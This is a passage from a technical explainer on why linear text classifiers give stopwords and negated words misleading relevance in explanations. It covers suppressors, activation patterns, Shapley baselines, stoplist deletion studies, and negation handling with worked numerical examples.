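The simplified Federalist calculation has the same structure. Its score is 2.71k − 2.8n, where k is the number of occurrences of "upon" and n is the essay's length in thousands of words. Length therefore has a negative weight, although length alone is not evidence of who wrote the essay. A classifier with no feature for length could estimate it from a word that both authors use equally often. If that word occurred 80 times per thousand words, its weight would be about −2.8/80, or −0.035. Over the 160 occurrences in a 2,000-word essay, this small weight adds up to −5.6, enough to outweigh two occurrences of "upon", which add 5.42.

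Dividing each post's values by the length of the vector, as Arras and colleagues did, removes the need for this correction. In the invented example, "doctor" then has a value of 0.371 in every medical post and 0.196 in every other post, so it separates the categories on its own. "The" has a value of 0.928 in medical posts and 0.981 in the rest. It had no association with the category before the division, but it has one now because every vector has the same length, so a larger value for "doctor" means a smaller value for "the". A small negative weight on "the" would now reflect a real difference in the values the classifier receives, though not in how people write.

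Normalisation corrects only for length. A topic word might also be more frequent in formal writing, and "the" could then help to correct for formality. In real text, a word like "the" would seldom be a pure suppressor. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues expect real suppressors to have at least a slight association with the target, and a suppressor's weight can reflect that association as well as a correction and some chance. Their formula also assumes normally distributed noise, and word counts do not fit that assumption because they are whole numbers and mostly zero.

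Critics of current explanation methods differ in emphasis on how often this matters in practice. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues write that suppressors are widespread in real datasets. Wilming, Budding and colleagues are more cautious, and write that the effect of suppressors on explanations is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields.

### The pattern of a linear model

Weights answer the question of how to combine the features to get the score. A different question is which features rise and fall with the score. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, proposed a way to get from one to the other, known as the activation pattern. The pattern value of a feature is its covariance with the model's output over the training data:

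aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, s).

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be above or below their averages together, negative when they tend to be on opposite sides of their averages, and zero when neither tendency holds. Multiplying the table of covariances between features by the weight vector gives the result for all features at once: a = Cov(x, x)·w.

In the simple case with weights 1 and −1, the output is z. The suppressor is pure noise and has no covariance with z, so its pattern value is zero. The calculation for partly shared noise takes one more step. The output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so

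a₂ = w₁·Cov(x₂, x₁) + w₂·Var(x₂) = α·c·s₁·s₂ − α·c·(s₁/s₂)·s₂² = 0.

The first term is positive when the noises are positively correlated, and the negative weight cancels it exactly. For the informative feature, the same calculation gives a₁ = α(1 + s₁²(1 − c²)), which is always positive. (The formula that Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues print lacks the 1, which is the variance of z, but this makes no difference to the suppressor.)

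In the medical example, the count of "the" is 7.5 below its average in both short posts and 7.5 above it in both long ones. The scores sum to zero within each pair, so the covariance between the count of "the" and the score is zero. The covariance for "doctor" is 2.125, so the pattern is non-zero only for "doctor".

Wilming, Budding and colleagues tested this on images of 8 × 8 pixels. They placed the signal for the category in the upper left and lower left, and added strong noise that spanned the upper left and upper right, so the right half had no relation to the category. Using 100 artificial datasets, they compared the pattern with several explanation methods, including LRP. When the signal was strong, the pattern separated the pixels with a signal from the others almost perfectly, while LRP did only moderately well. In one dataset they show in detail, LRP gave the upper right, which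 contained only noise, much more importance than the lower left, which contained signal without that noise.

However, the pattern depends on covariance, so a word can have a large pattern value even if its weight is zero. If "physician" always occurs alongside "doctor" but has a weight of zero, its count still rises and falls with the score. The pattern would make "physician" look important even though it did not affect the decision.

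The pattern also doesn't explain a single text, since it is the same for all of them. Kindermans and colleagues proposed PatternAttribution, which in a linear model multiplies each word's weight by its pattern value and then by the text's score, with the pattern scaled so that the shares add up to the score. This divides every text's score among the words in the same proportions. For the long medical post, "doctor" gets the full +2 and "the" gets 0, which seems sensible, but a post that never mentions "doctor" would also have its whole score assigned to "doctor". Wilming, Budding and colleagues saw a related effect with images, where the explanation of a single image hardly resembled it and instead followed the overall statistics of the training data.

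The pattern still helps explain why a stopword has a weight. If the weight stays much the same after retraining on new posts, chance is an unlikely explanation. Such a word has a real association if its average value also differs between the categories in new posts. If the average doesn't differ and the pattern value is close to zero, the word is probably a suppressor. These estimates come from a limited number of posts, so none will be exactly zero. With 35,788 words, a test that wrongly flags 5% of unassociated words could flag up to 1,789 of them.

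### Is relevance for an unassociated word an error?

Suppose "the" is a pure suppressor and an explanation gives it a relevance of −6. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues would consider this a fault in the explanation method. They require methods to have what they call the statistical association property, which means that a method marks a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the target.

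Their argument is based on how people use explanations. They describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a good model may use age to correct the reading. A doctor who sees age highlighted may wrongly conclude that older people get the disease more often. Wilming, Budding and colleagues add that a doctor who knows the highlighted variable is unrelated to the disease may reject a good model. Checks for discrimination have the same problem. A hiring model with a weight on sex may be using sex to predict performance or to remove the effect of sex from another measurement, and the weight doesn't show which.

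Haufe, Wilming and colleagues also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor in any ordinary sense. In one of their examples, x₁ = y − x₂, where y is the target. The model adds x₁ and x₂, so its output is y. When x₂ changes in the world, x₁ changes with it and the output stays the same, so it is odd to say that the model's decision is based on x₂.

On the opposing view, an explanation only needs to be faithful. Bach and colleagues' requirements for LRP fit this view because they concern the score and the sign of each contribution, not the training data. The best argument for this view is that a faithful explanation correctly predicts what happens when a text changes. Adding seven more occurrences of "the" to the long medical post lowers the score from +2 to −0.1, so the post is no longer classified as medical. Relevance shows this effect, while the pattern value of "the" is zero. A developer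 who removed "the" for that reason would also get a worse classifier, with at most three of the four posts right even after retraining.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that knowing a feature's influence on the model can be useful, for example when debugging. But they reply that correlated features can't vary independently, so changing only the count of "the" produces a text unlike those the model was trained on, and we can learn little about the model's normal use from its behaviour on such a text. This argument is good for brain scans, where nobody can adjust one measurement at will. It is weaker for text, because anyone can add or delete a word, and some people write in unusual ways without trying to fool anybody. For example, a 400-word post on a non-medical subject, written as brief notes, might contain "doctor" four times and "the" only five times. It would score +2.5, and the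 classifier would wrongly label it medical. To understand that mistake, one has to know that "the" has a negative weight.

No method can fully satisfy both the statistical association property and a requirement from Sundararajan and colleagues that Haufe, Wilming and colleagues quote. Under that requirement, if an input differs from its baseline in only one feature and the model's predictions differ, that feature must receive some importance. The long medical post scores +2 and a copy without "the" scores +8, so "the" must receive relevance under this requirement, but the statistical association property does not allow it.

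Haufe, Wilming and colleagues themselves allow for more than one notion of a correct explanation, depending on what the reader needs to know. On that basis, −6 for "the" is correct as an account of how the classifier arrived at +2, but wrong as a measure of how typical the word is of medical posts. Arras and colleagues' heatmaps show how the classifier arrived at its score, but someone who calls the coloured stopwords mistakes usually wants to know which words are typical of medical posts. To support that criticism, they would have to compare how often "the" occurs in medical posts and in the other posts, which the heatmap doesn't show.

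## Ways to reduce stopword relevance and what each one costs

Changing how words are counted shrinks a stopword's value, and changing the training penalty can remove its weight. One can also delete stopwords before training, or keep the classifier unchanged and compare each text with an average text instead of an empty one. How well each method works depends on why the stopword had relevance.

### Logarithmic counts

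With raw counts, twenty occurrences of a word count twenty times as much as one. Stanford NLP's *Sublinear tf scaling* (2008), a page from an information retrieval textbook, says twenty occurrences are unlikely to be twenty times as significant, and describes a common replacement, the logarithm of the count. Patterson's *Vector Space Scoring* gives the usual formula as 1 + log(count) if the word occurs and 0 if it doesn't. scikit-learn offers logarithmic counts as an option but uses raw counts by default.

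In the invented 400-word post, "the" occurs 20 times and "orbit" twice. Multiplying these counts by the document-frequency factors of 1.12 and 5.32 gives "the" a value of 22.5 and "orbit" 10.6. With natural logarithms, the counts become 4.00 and 1.69 and the values become 4.5 and 9.0, so "the" goes from about twice the value of "orbit" to half of it. The change would also help with "she", whose 18 occurrences in one medical post count as 3.9 on the logarithmic scale.

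Logarithmic scaling also shrinks real differences in usage. If one person writes "the" 20 times per post and another writes it 10 times, the raw counts differ by a factor of 2 and the logarithmic ones by a factor of 1.2. Length normalisation also no longer fully removes the effect of post length. With raw counts, repeating the full text of a post leaves its final values unchanged, but with logarithmic counts it raises the value of "orbit" by 41% and that of "the" by only 17% before normalisation, so the balance between them depends on the length of the post.

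Taking logarithms shrinks only the value, and training can compensate with a larger weight. In the example of the four medical and non-medical posts, the classifier used the count of "the" to correct for length. With logarithmic counts, a weight of 1 on "doctor", a weight of −1 on "the" and a bias of 1.26 classify all four posts correctly. (With a suitable bias, any weight on "the" between −0.5 and −1.5 would work; −1 is the midpoint, as −0.3 was for raw counts.) In the long medical post, "doctor" now contributes +3.1 and "the" contributes −4.0, compared with +8 and −6 before, so the stopword now has a larger effect than the topical word. Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing the counts, so the classifier now corrects the frequency of "doctor" for post length more accurately, and it needs the count of "the" to do so.

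### A document-frequency factor that can reach zero

The other reason "the" has a high value is that scikit-learn adds 1 to the logarithm in its document-frequency factor, so the factor cannot fall below 1. The original factor, proposed by Karen Spärck Jones in 1972, had no such minimum, as Robertson recounts in a review for the *Journal of Documentation*. For a word found in n of N texts, it was the logarithm of N/n, which is zero when the word is in every text. Horn and colleagues also use this version.

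The table shows what the two changes do to the invented post, separately and together.

| Counts | Leading 1 | Value of "the" | Value of "orbit" | Weight "the" needs to match a weight of 1 on "orbit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | yes | 22.5 | 10.6 | 0.47 |
| Logarithmic | yes | 4.5 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Raw | no | 2.5 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Logarithmic | no | 0.49 | 7.3 | 15 |

The penalty on squared weights strengthens the effect. With raw counts, the penalty favoured "the" over "orbit" by a factor of about 4.5. Without the leading 1, it favours "orbit" by a factor of about 12, which pushes training toward other words.

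But the factor depends only on how many texts contain a word, not on how often they use it. If two authors both used "the" in every essay, but one used it twice as often, the factor would be zero and the classifier couldn't use the difference. A short text can lose all its features this way. In one of scikit-learn's worked examples, the first of three words occurs in all six texts, and three of the texts contain no other word. Those three have a value for that word with the floor, but without it they become lists of zeros, and the classifier can score them only by the bias.

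Inverse document frequency weighting also leaves many stopwords with substantial relevance. A word that occurs in half of the texts still gets a factor of ln(2), or 0.69, so "she" and "my" would keep much of their value in most collections. scikit-learn's guide also quotes a textbook version of the formula, ln(N/(1 + n)), which falls slightly below zero for a word found in every text. In the four-sentence practice corpus, it gives "the" a factor of −0.22, so a positive weight would lower the score. With thousands of texts, this effect is negligible.

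### A penalty that sets weights to zero

A penalty on absolute weights acts on the weight directly. Let the penalty be λ times the sum of the absolute weights, and let qᵢ again be the probability that a logistic regression assigns to the wrong answer for post i. The weight of word j is then exactly zero whenever

|Σᵢ yᵢ qᵢ xᵢⱼ| ≤ λ.

The sum inside the bars is the difference between the pushes the word gets from posts inside and outside the category. Any difference produced a weight under the squared penalty, but now it has to exceed λ, which removes many of the weights that arose from small chance imbalances.

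However, the penalty is less suited to stopwords than to some other words. It applies to the weight, while the sum also depends on the values, and "the" has large values in nearly every post. A small difference between the categories can therefore lift "the" over the threshold when the same relative difference would not be enough for a rarer word. The penalty also does not remove a word that corrects for length or noise if the correction reduces the loss enough.

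Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, trained linear SVMs with both penalties, which allows a direct comparison of accuracy.

| Task | Squared penalty | Absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative Yelp reviews | 92.3% | 91.5% |
| Positive or negative sentences | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| Genuine or fake hotel reviews | 86.3% | 84.4% |

The sparse model is slightly less accurate in all three tasks. Its 1.9-point gap on the hotel collection amounts to about five reviews, because only a fifth of the 1,200 reviews are used for testing. On the Yelp reviews, the two SVMs' ten most important words overlapped more than those of any other pair among the five models in the study. That suggests the absolute penalty mainly removes small weights, so a stopword near the top of the list could easily stay there.

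Sparse weights don't guarantee a clean heatmap either. The rule of Arras and colleagues still gives a word with zero weight a share of the bias, so the word stays coloured unless the explanation reports the bias separately.

The explanation method can itself introduce stopwords. Lai and colleagues explained the squared-penalty SVM's decision on a review of a burrito restaurant, first by ranking the words by absolute weight. The top ten included "sauce", "seating" and "fresh", but also "can" and "even". They then used LIME, which deletes words at random and fits a sparse linear model to the changes in the output. Its top ten shared five words with the first list and added "the", "be", "and" and "you". LIME had only the SVM's yes-or-no output for each altered text, coded as 0.999 or 0.001, which may have made its estimates noisy. Whatever the cause, stopwords took up much of LIME's top ten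 even though its model was sparse.

### Measuring from the average text

Multiplying weight by value measures each word's contribution against a baseline of an empty text, where every value is zero. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe LRP in general as using a baseline of zero. An empty text is an odd baseline for "the", since hardly any English text lacks the word. One could use the average text instead.

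Shapley values provide a principled way to do this. In game theory, they divide a payout among players who earned it together. If the players join one at a time, a player's Shapley value is how much the payout rises when that player joins, averaged over all possible orders. To explain a classifier, the words are the players and the score is the payout. A word "joins" when its actual value becomes known, and until then the calculation averages over the values it could take.

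For most models this is laborious, because the number of possible groups of players doubles with each feature. For a linear model with independent features it is easy. Let mᵢ be the average of xᵢ. Learning the value of word i changes the expected score by wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), whichever other words are already known, so the order makes no difference. As Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, show, the result is

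φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ), with a starting score φ₀ = b + Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ.

The starting score is the average score over all texts, and adding every φᵢ to it gives the score of the text being explained. Lundberg and Lee give b alone as the starting score, but then the total is correct only if the average contributions sum to zero.

The following table applies the formula to the invented space post, with made-up averages and one absent word.

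| Word | Value xᵢ | Average mᵢ | Weight | From the empty text, wᵢxᵢ | From the average text, wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ) | Moved into the starting score, wᵢmᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.333 | 0.320 | 0.10 | 0.0333 | 0.0013 | 0.0320 |
| orbit | 0.158 | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.0316 | 0.0312 | 0.0004 |
| car | 0 | 0.010 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.0060 | −0.0060 |

This post uses "the" at close to the usual rate, so the word's relevance drops from the highest in the table to almost none. Most of its contribution is now in the starting score, where it belongs if every text gets roughly the same amount. The relevance of "orbit" barely changes, because the average text hardly contains the word. The starting score also includes the bias, so the bias doesn't need to be divided among the words. The classifier doesn't change, so it loses no accuracy.

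"Car" now has positive relevance for space although it isn't in the post, because its weight is negative and its absence raises the score relative to the average. SHAP's *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression*, a tutorial for a tool that computes these values, explains a classifier of film reviews and finds that absent words are often just as important as present ones, such as "bad" in a review that doesn't contain it. Giving relevance to absent words is a reasonable way to explain the score, but a heatmap of the text can't show them. For the SVM of Arras and colleagues, some 70,000 words are missing from a typical post, and each could have a little unseen relevance.

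The average text is also a strange baseline because it contains a small fraction of every word in the vocabulary, which no real post does. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) considers the average a reasonable baseline for linear models but points out that the mean of a discrete feature generally has no natural interpretation.

Changing the baseline doesn't remove the relevance of a word that the classifier uses as a correction. In the four medical and non-medical posts, "doctor" occurs 3.75 times on average and has a weight of 1, while "the" occurs 12.5 times on average and has a weight of −0.3.

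| Post | "doctor", from the empty text | "the", from the empty text | "doctor", from the average text | "the", from the average text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, medical | +8 | −6 | +4.25 | −2.25 | +2.0 |
| Short, medical | +2 | −1.5 | −1.75 | +2.25 | +0.5 |

The explanation improves for the long post, where the relevance of "the" shrinks from −6 to −2.25, but it gets worse for the short post. There, "the" now counts as evidence for medicine and "doctor" as evidence against it, because the post is short and contains both words less often than average. The arithmetic is correct, but a reader who saw "doctor" in blue would probably think the classifier was broken.

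The formula also assumes that words occur independently, which they don't. Aas and colleagues warn that this assumption can lead to very wrong explanations even for a simple linear model. Their alternative estimates the unknown values from the known ones, so the presence of "doctor" in a text raises the expected count of "patient". But in an example in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, this gives a feature with a weight of zero as much credit as the feature it is correlated with. The activation pattern can similarly make an unused word look important.

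### Deleting stopwords

Deleting stopwords is the bluntest and most common remedy. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025), a survey, reports that it is the most frequently used preprocessing step in the literature. The program removes every word on a stoplist before it counts anything. A deleted word can have no relevance, whether its weight would have come from a real difference, from chance or from a correction.

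Stoplists were not designed for classifiers. Dickinson (2026), in *Stop Removing Stopwords*, traces them to the wish to save storage and to Hans Peter Luhn, who argued at IBM in the late 1950s that words of medium frequency are best for telling documents apart. Dropping common words made a search index 30 to 50% smaller. Later lists were copied from program to program, and for a long time scikit-learn's maintainers didn't know where theirs came from. Search engines have since largely abandoned stoplists. Earlier tests of deletion had mixed results. Dickinson reports that ready-made lists made sentiment classification on Twitter worse, and that their apparent benefit in topic models, which group texts without labels, was mostly superficial. Alhenawi (2024), in *Effects of term weighting approach with and without stop words removing*, found that deletion made a classifier more accurate, but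 the test used only 322 Arabic texts about six topics as different as agriculture and sport.

Dickinson ran a much larger test on US Supreme Court opinions. One task was to tell liberal from conservative decisions (7,668 opinions), and the other was to tell whether a decision rested on constitutional law (7,001 opinions). He set aside a tenth of each collection for testing. The classifier was a logistic regression with a squared penalty on TF-IDF values with logarithmic counts, so it already used one of the remedies above. Its features were the 150,000 most frequent single words and phrases of up to three words.

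He measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two shares: the share of texts assigned to a category that belong there, and the share of the category's texts that the classifier finds. With all words kept, F1 was 0.682 for ideology and 0.919 for type of law. He then deleted the words on each of three widely used lists and retrained, once with phrases of up to three words and once with phrases of up to two. The table gives the change in F1 on the test opinions.

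| Stoplist | Words on the list | Ideology, phrases up to 3 | Ideology, phrases up to 2 | Type of law, phrases up to 3 | Type of law, phrases up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 318 | −0.0143 | −0.0131 | −0.0013 | −0.0057 |
| NLTK | 198 | −0.0048 | −0.0118 | −0.0013 | −0.0014 |
| spaCy | 326 | −0.0168 | −0.0159 | −0.0028 | −0.0056 |

All twelve changes are negative, but none is statistically significant. The largest, −0.0168, corresponds to roughly 13 of the 766 test opinions. Twelve losses out of twelve are less striking than they would be if the tests were independent, because the lists share many words and the two tasks share most of their opinions. Dickinson therefore attaches no probability to the result.

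To test whether the lists had simply been the wrong ones, Dickinson built a new list for each task. He deleted each of about 18,500 words in turn, retrained the classifier each time, and kept the words whose deletion raised F1 in the training opinions by more than the measurement error. This took over four hundred hours of computing and yielded only 78 words for ideology and 95 for type of law. Deleting the whole list changed F1 on the test opinions by +0.0023 (95% interval −0.0124 to +0.0170) for ideology and +0.0001 (−0.0082 to +0.0085) for type of law.

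The gains from the 78 single deletions add up to 0.107, but when Dickinson deleted all 78 words together and tested on the same training opinions, the gain was 0.0083. Most of the gains from single deletions came from the same borderline opinions. The 78 deletions changed a classification 2,890 times in total, but they affected only 330 different opinions.

Deleting "and" raised F1 for ideology by 0.0019, while deleting "or" lowered it by the same amount. Dickinson explains this by the effect on phrases. "Cruel and unusual punishment" is too long for a three-word feature, but deleting "and" leaves "cruel unusual punishment", which fits. The same deletion destroys every phrase that contained "and", so whether it helps depends on which phrases matter for the task. Conjunctions can also carry meaning. The US Constitution has both a Privileges and Immunities Clause and a Privileges or Immunities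 Clause, and a stoplist makes their names identical.

The mechanism is real, but it may not explain these two numbers. Dickinson puts the typical error of a single measurement on this task at about 0.0009, so each effect is only twice the typical error, and he picked the pair out of thousands of words. His repeat measurements indicate that the true effects of different words differ by less than his method can detect. A second run on other opinions could well reverse the order of "and" and "or".

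The experiment's features included phrases, so it doesn't cleanly test a classifier that uses only single words. Deleting a stopword from such a classifier's input removes one value and, through length normalisation, rescales the others, but it can't create or destroy phrases. Dickinson thinks the ready-made lists most likely did harm by removing useful phrases, which couldn't happen with single words. The results are still evidence against the belief that deletion generally improves accuracy, at least for Supreme Court opinions, although the experiment could have missed a benefit of up to about 0.015 for ideology.

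Anyone who deletes stopwords anyway has to check the list. scikit-learn's documentation warns that popular lists may include "computer", which is a useful word when one of the categories is computer graphics. The list also has to match the way the program splits words. scikit-learn splits "we've" into "we" and "ve", so a list that contains "we've" but not "ve" leaves "ve" in the text. Many lists also contain "not", and deleting it removes word pairs such as "not good" that a classifier may use to handle negation.

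Deleting stopwords also changes the explanation of the remaining words. In the medical example, "the" was the only measure of length. Without it, a weight of 1 on "doctor" gives that word a relevance of +4 in the long non-medical post and +2 in the short medical one. The heatmap would colour only the topical word "doctor", but more strongly in the non-medical post.

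## Negation and word sense in a model with one weight per word

A linear bag-of-words classifier of film reviews will usually colour "good" as praise in "the acting is not good", because it has a single weight for "good" and applies it even after "not". The remedies for stopwords don't help, because "good" really is related to the category.

### Four texts that no single-word classifier can sort

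Suppose "good" and "not bad" are positive reviews, while "bad" and "not good" are negative ones. Each word occurs in two of the four texts, so all three have the same document-frequency factor. After length normalisation, a word on its own has a value of 1, and each word in a two-word text has a value of 1/√2, or about 0.707. Let g, d and n be the weights of "good", "bad" and "not", and b the bias. The classifier gets all four reviews right only if every condition in the table holds.

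| Review | Correct category | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| good | positive | g + b > 0 |
| bad | negative | d + b < 0 |
| not good | negative | 0.707(n + g) + b < 0 |
| not bad | positive | 0.707(n + d) + b > 0 |

The classifier must score "good" higher than "bad", so the weight g for "good" must be larger than the weight d for "bad". It must also score "not bad" higher than "not good". Both of those scores include the weight n for "not" and the bias b, so d must be larger than g. These two requirements contradict each other for any n and b, so more training data wouldn't help. The classifier can get at most three of the four phrases right. For example, weights of 1, −1 and −2 for "good", "bad" and "not", with no bias, get everything right except "not bad".

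With raw counts, adding "not" to a text changes its score by the weight of "not", whichever word comes next. This single weight can't represent negation, which would have to lower the score when "not" comes before "good" and raise it when "not" comes before "bad".

The proof depends on the three words having equal factors. If the factor for "bad" were 1.5 times as large as the other two, "bad" would have a value of 0.832 in "not bad", while "good" would still have 0.707 in "not good". A classifier could use this difference to give each review a score of +1 or −1, but it would need weights of about 52 for "good", 50 for "bad" and 19 for "not", with a bias of −51. Any reasonable penalty on large weights prevents this, and even without one, a classifier that gives "bad" a weight of +50 hasn't learned much about negation.

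### The weights that training produces

Naive Bayes, another simple classifier, has weights that one can calculate by hand. Wang and Manning (2012), in *Baselines and Bigrams*, write it as a linear classifier in which a word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its share of all words in positive texts to its share in negative texts. In an invented set of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, with the same total number of words in each class, the bias is zero and a word's weight depends only on its counts in the two classes.

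| Phrase | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Score of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" without "not" | 300 | 100 | +0.37 |
| "not good" | 20 | 120 | −0.32 |
| "bad" without "not" | 50 | 250 | −0.90 |
| "not bad" | 60 | 20 | −1.59 |
| "not" before other words | 120 | 260 | −0.69 |

"Good" occurs in 320 positive and 220 negative reviews, so its weight is ln(320/220), or +0.37. Its plain uses alone would have given +1.10, and its negated uses alone −1.79. "Bad" has a weight of ln(110/270), or −0.90. "Not" occurs in 200 positive and 400 negative reviews, so its weight is −0.69.

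These weights get three of the four phrases right. The exception is "not bad", which they score as even more negative than "bad", although three quarters of the reviews that contain "not bad" are positive.

Logistic regression and SVMs fit all the weights together, so the weight for "not" can account for some of the negative reviews that contain "good". If no review with an un-negated "good" also contained "not", an unpenalized logistic regression on these two words alone would give "good" a weight of +0.48 and "not" −0.97. The weight for "good" recovers slightly but is still well below +1.10.

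The negative weight of "not" reflects a real association, since people use negation more often in negative reviews than in positive ones. *Thumbs up?*, a 2002 study of film reviews by Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, found similar signals. Two graduate students each listed words they expected to indicate praise or criticism, and counting those words classified 58% and 64% of reviews correctly. A list of fourteen items chosen after looking at word counts reached 69%, although those counts included the test reviews. The list included "still" as a positive sign and the question mark as a negative one. Few people would think of either, but reviewers write sentences like "Still, though, it was worth seeing" and ask what the director was thinking.

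### One review explained

With the naive Bayes weights for "not" and "good" and zero for the other words, "the acting is not good" has a score of −0.32, so the classifier correctly classifies the review as negative. In the heatmap, "not" is blue (relevance −0.69) and "good" is red (+0.37). Someone who reads the red as praise for the acting will conclude that the classifier misunderstood the sentence or that the explanation is broken.

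The explanation is still accurate, because "good" did raise the classifier's score, and deleting it lowers the score to −0.69. "Not" contributed −0.69 because it is common in negative reviews, and it would have contributed the same amount anywhere else in the text, so the classifier classified the review correctly without connecting the two words.

The heatmap also lets readers predict where the classifier will fail. In "the acting is not bad", "not" and "bad" are both blue and the score is −1.59, a confident mistake. A heatmap that coloured "good" blue in the first review would look more sensible, but it would hide the weakness that causes the second error.

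This weakness is less visible in long reviews. Wiegand, Balahur and colleagues (2010) point out in *A Survey on the Role of Negation in Sentiment Analysis* that if a text contains twenty opinions and only one or two are negated, the others can still produce the right total.

The classifier can also misjudge a long review in which no negation word precedes the praise. Pang and colleagues describe a review that calls a film's plot great and its supporting cast good and says the film should be brilliant, but concludes that it can't hold up. A heatmap would probably show a lot of red, and the classifier would probably call the review positive, because nothing in a bag of words marks the last sentence as the one that matters.

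### Words with two senses

Pang and colleagues give the example of "love", which expresses an opinion in "I love this movie" but describes the plot in "this is a love story". Suppose the verb occurs in 90 positive and 30 negative reviews, and "love story" occurs in 60 of each. Separate weights would be +1.10 for the verb and zero for the noun. A single-word classifier combines the counts into 150 positive and 90 negative, which gives both uses a weight of +0.51.

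In the sentence "it is a love story about two spies", "love" has a relevance of +0.51, and if the other words have weights near zero, the classifier labels the sentence positive. Highlighting "love" accurately reflects how the classifier works, since it adds 0.51 to the score of any review that contains the word, but the highlight is misleading about what the sentence means. A weight of −0.51 on "story" would cancel the contribution of "love" here, but it would also lower the score of "a wonderful story".

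Word sense usually causes fewer errors when the categories are topics. "Drive" can refer to a disk or a car, but a post about disks will probably also contain "disk" or "files", which are evidence for the topic on their own, so the total can favor the right topic even if the weight for "drive" favors the wrong one. "Not" gives little information about what is being negated. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) makes the same distinction for language models. If the question is which country the Colosseum is in, "Colosseum" and "country" each independently support the answer "Italy". In "an animal that is not an amphibian", "not" doesn't help to choose an answer until the model combines it with "amphibian".

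Some changes of sense run into the same limit as negation. "Unpredictable plot" and "predictable steering" are positive, while "predictable plot" and "unpredictable steering" are negative. The two positive phrases together contain the same four words as the two negative ones. With equal factors, a single-word classifier must give both pairs the same total score, so it can't classify all four phrases correctly.

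Pang and colleagues tried to separate senses by tagging every word with its part of speech, so that "love" as a verb and "love" as a noun became two features. This increased the number of features from 16,165 to 16,695. Accuracy rose from 81.0% to 81.5% for naive Bayes, fell from 82.9% to 81.9% for the SVM, and stayed at 80.4% for maximum entropy classification (logistic regression). Many words have two senses with the same part of speech, which the tags cannot separate. "Drive", for example, is a noun in both "hard drive" and "a long drive".

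### Marking negated words

The obvious way to handle negation is to give a negated word its own weight. Pang and colleagues adapted a technique from Das and Chen, who had used it on messages about stocks. They added the tag NOT_ to every word between a negation word and the next punctuation mark, so "not very good" became "not NOT_very NOT_good".

In the invented reviews, this gives weights of +1.10 for "good", −1.79 for "NOT_good", −1.61 for "bad" and +1.10 for "NOT_bad". The weight for "not" stays at −0.69. "Not good" now scores −2.48 and "not bad" scores +0.41, so the classifier gets all four phrases right. The heatmap is also easier to read because the negated "good" is blue.

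The gain on real reviews was tiny. Pang and colleagues report, without giving figures, that removing the tags had a negligible but on average slightly harmful effect. Wiegand and colleagues blame sparse data as well as the redundancy of long reviews. Tagging can at most double the vocabulary, but most words are negated only once or twice in a collection, too few times to learn a reliable weight. Pang and colleagues also dropped every feature that occurred fewer than four times, so they probably discarded most of the tagged words. Discarding "NOT_gripping" removes the word from the score entirely, whereas an untagged "gripping" would have counted, though with the wrong sign.

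The rule also marks words that aren't negated. Wiegand and colleagues give the example "Not only is this phone expensive but it is also heavy", in which "not" doesn't negate anything. The rule would still mark "expensive" and "heavy", because no punctuation separates them from "not". It would miss "less practical" and "I fail to see why", which reverse or weaken an opinion without a negation word.

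### Word pairs as features

A classifier can instead use pairs of neighbouring words alongside single words, so that "not good" and "not bad" become features. Pang and colleagues added the 16,165 most frequent pairs, doubling the number of features to 32,330. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 82.7% for the SVM and from 81.0% to 80.6% for naive Bayes, but rose from 80.4% to 80.8% for maximum entropy. They concluded that pairs were not an effective way to capture context in their setting.

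Ten years later, Wang and Manning found that word pairs improved accuracy on every sentiment task they tried. The table shows some of their SVM results. The last column is roughly the difference in accuracy needed for statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Task | Single words | With word pairs | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence film reviews | 76.2% | 77.7% | 0.8 |
| Customer reviews | 79.0% | 80.8% | 1.3 |
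| 2,000 full-length film reviews | 86.25% | 87.40% | 1.5 |
| 50,000 full-length film reviews | 86.95% | 89.16% | 0.4 |
| Atheism and religion newsgroups | 82.6% | 83.7% | 2.9 |
| Baseball and cryptography newsgroups | 98.3% | 97.7% | 0.5 |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Pang and colleagues had 1,400 reviews, and Wang and Manning's gain from word pairs is too small to be significant on a similar collection of 2,000. The gain is clearest on the 50,000 reviews. A word pair is always rarer than either of its words, so the classifier needs more text to learn a weight for it. The newsgroup results are mixed, probably because a few keywords are often enough to identify a topic.

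The number of possible features also grows quickly. A vocabulary of 16,165 words allows about 261 million ordered pairs. Only a small fraction occur, and many of those are too rare to be useful. Longer phrases are rarer still, and Wang and Manning report that adding three-word phrases made accuracy slightly worse.

Pairs also miss any negation that isn't next to the word it negates. The lecture slides *Sentiment Analysis* give the example "this movie was not really very enjoyable". Its pairs include "not really" and "very enjoyable", but none joins "not" to "enjoyable". The slides suggest adding a "not X" feature for every word X that follows "not", which again amounts to marking negated words.

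A word pair's weight can be too small to offset the weights of its own words. In the invented reviews, naive Bayes would give the pair "not bad" a weight of +1.10, but "not" and "bad" would still contribute −0.69 and −0.90, for a total of −0.49. An SVM or a logistic regression could give the pair a larger weight to compensate.

Pairs also make the explanation less clear-cut. In "not good", the pair has a weight of −1.79 and the word "good" has +0.37. If the heatmap splits the pair's contribution equally between its two words, "good" ends up at −0.52 and turns blue, but it stays red if the heatmap shows the pair separately. The classifier is the same in both cases, so the colour of "good" depends on how the heatmap displays the pair.

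### Negation in neural networks

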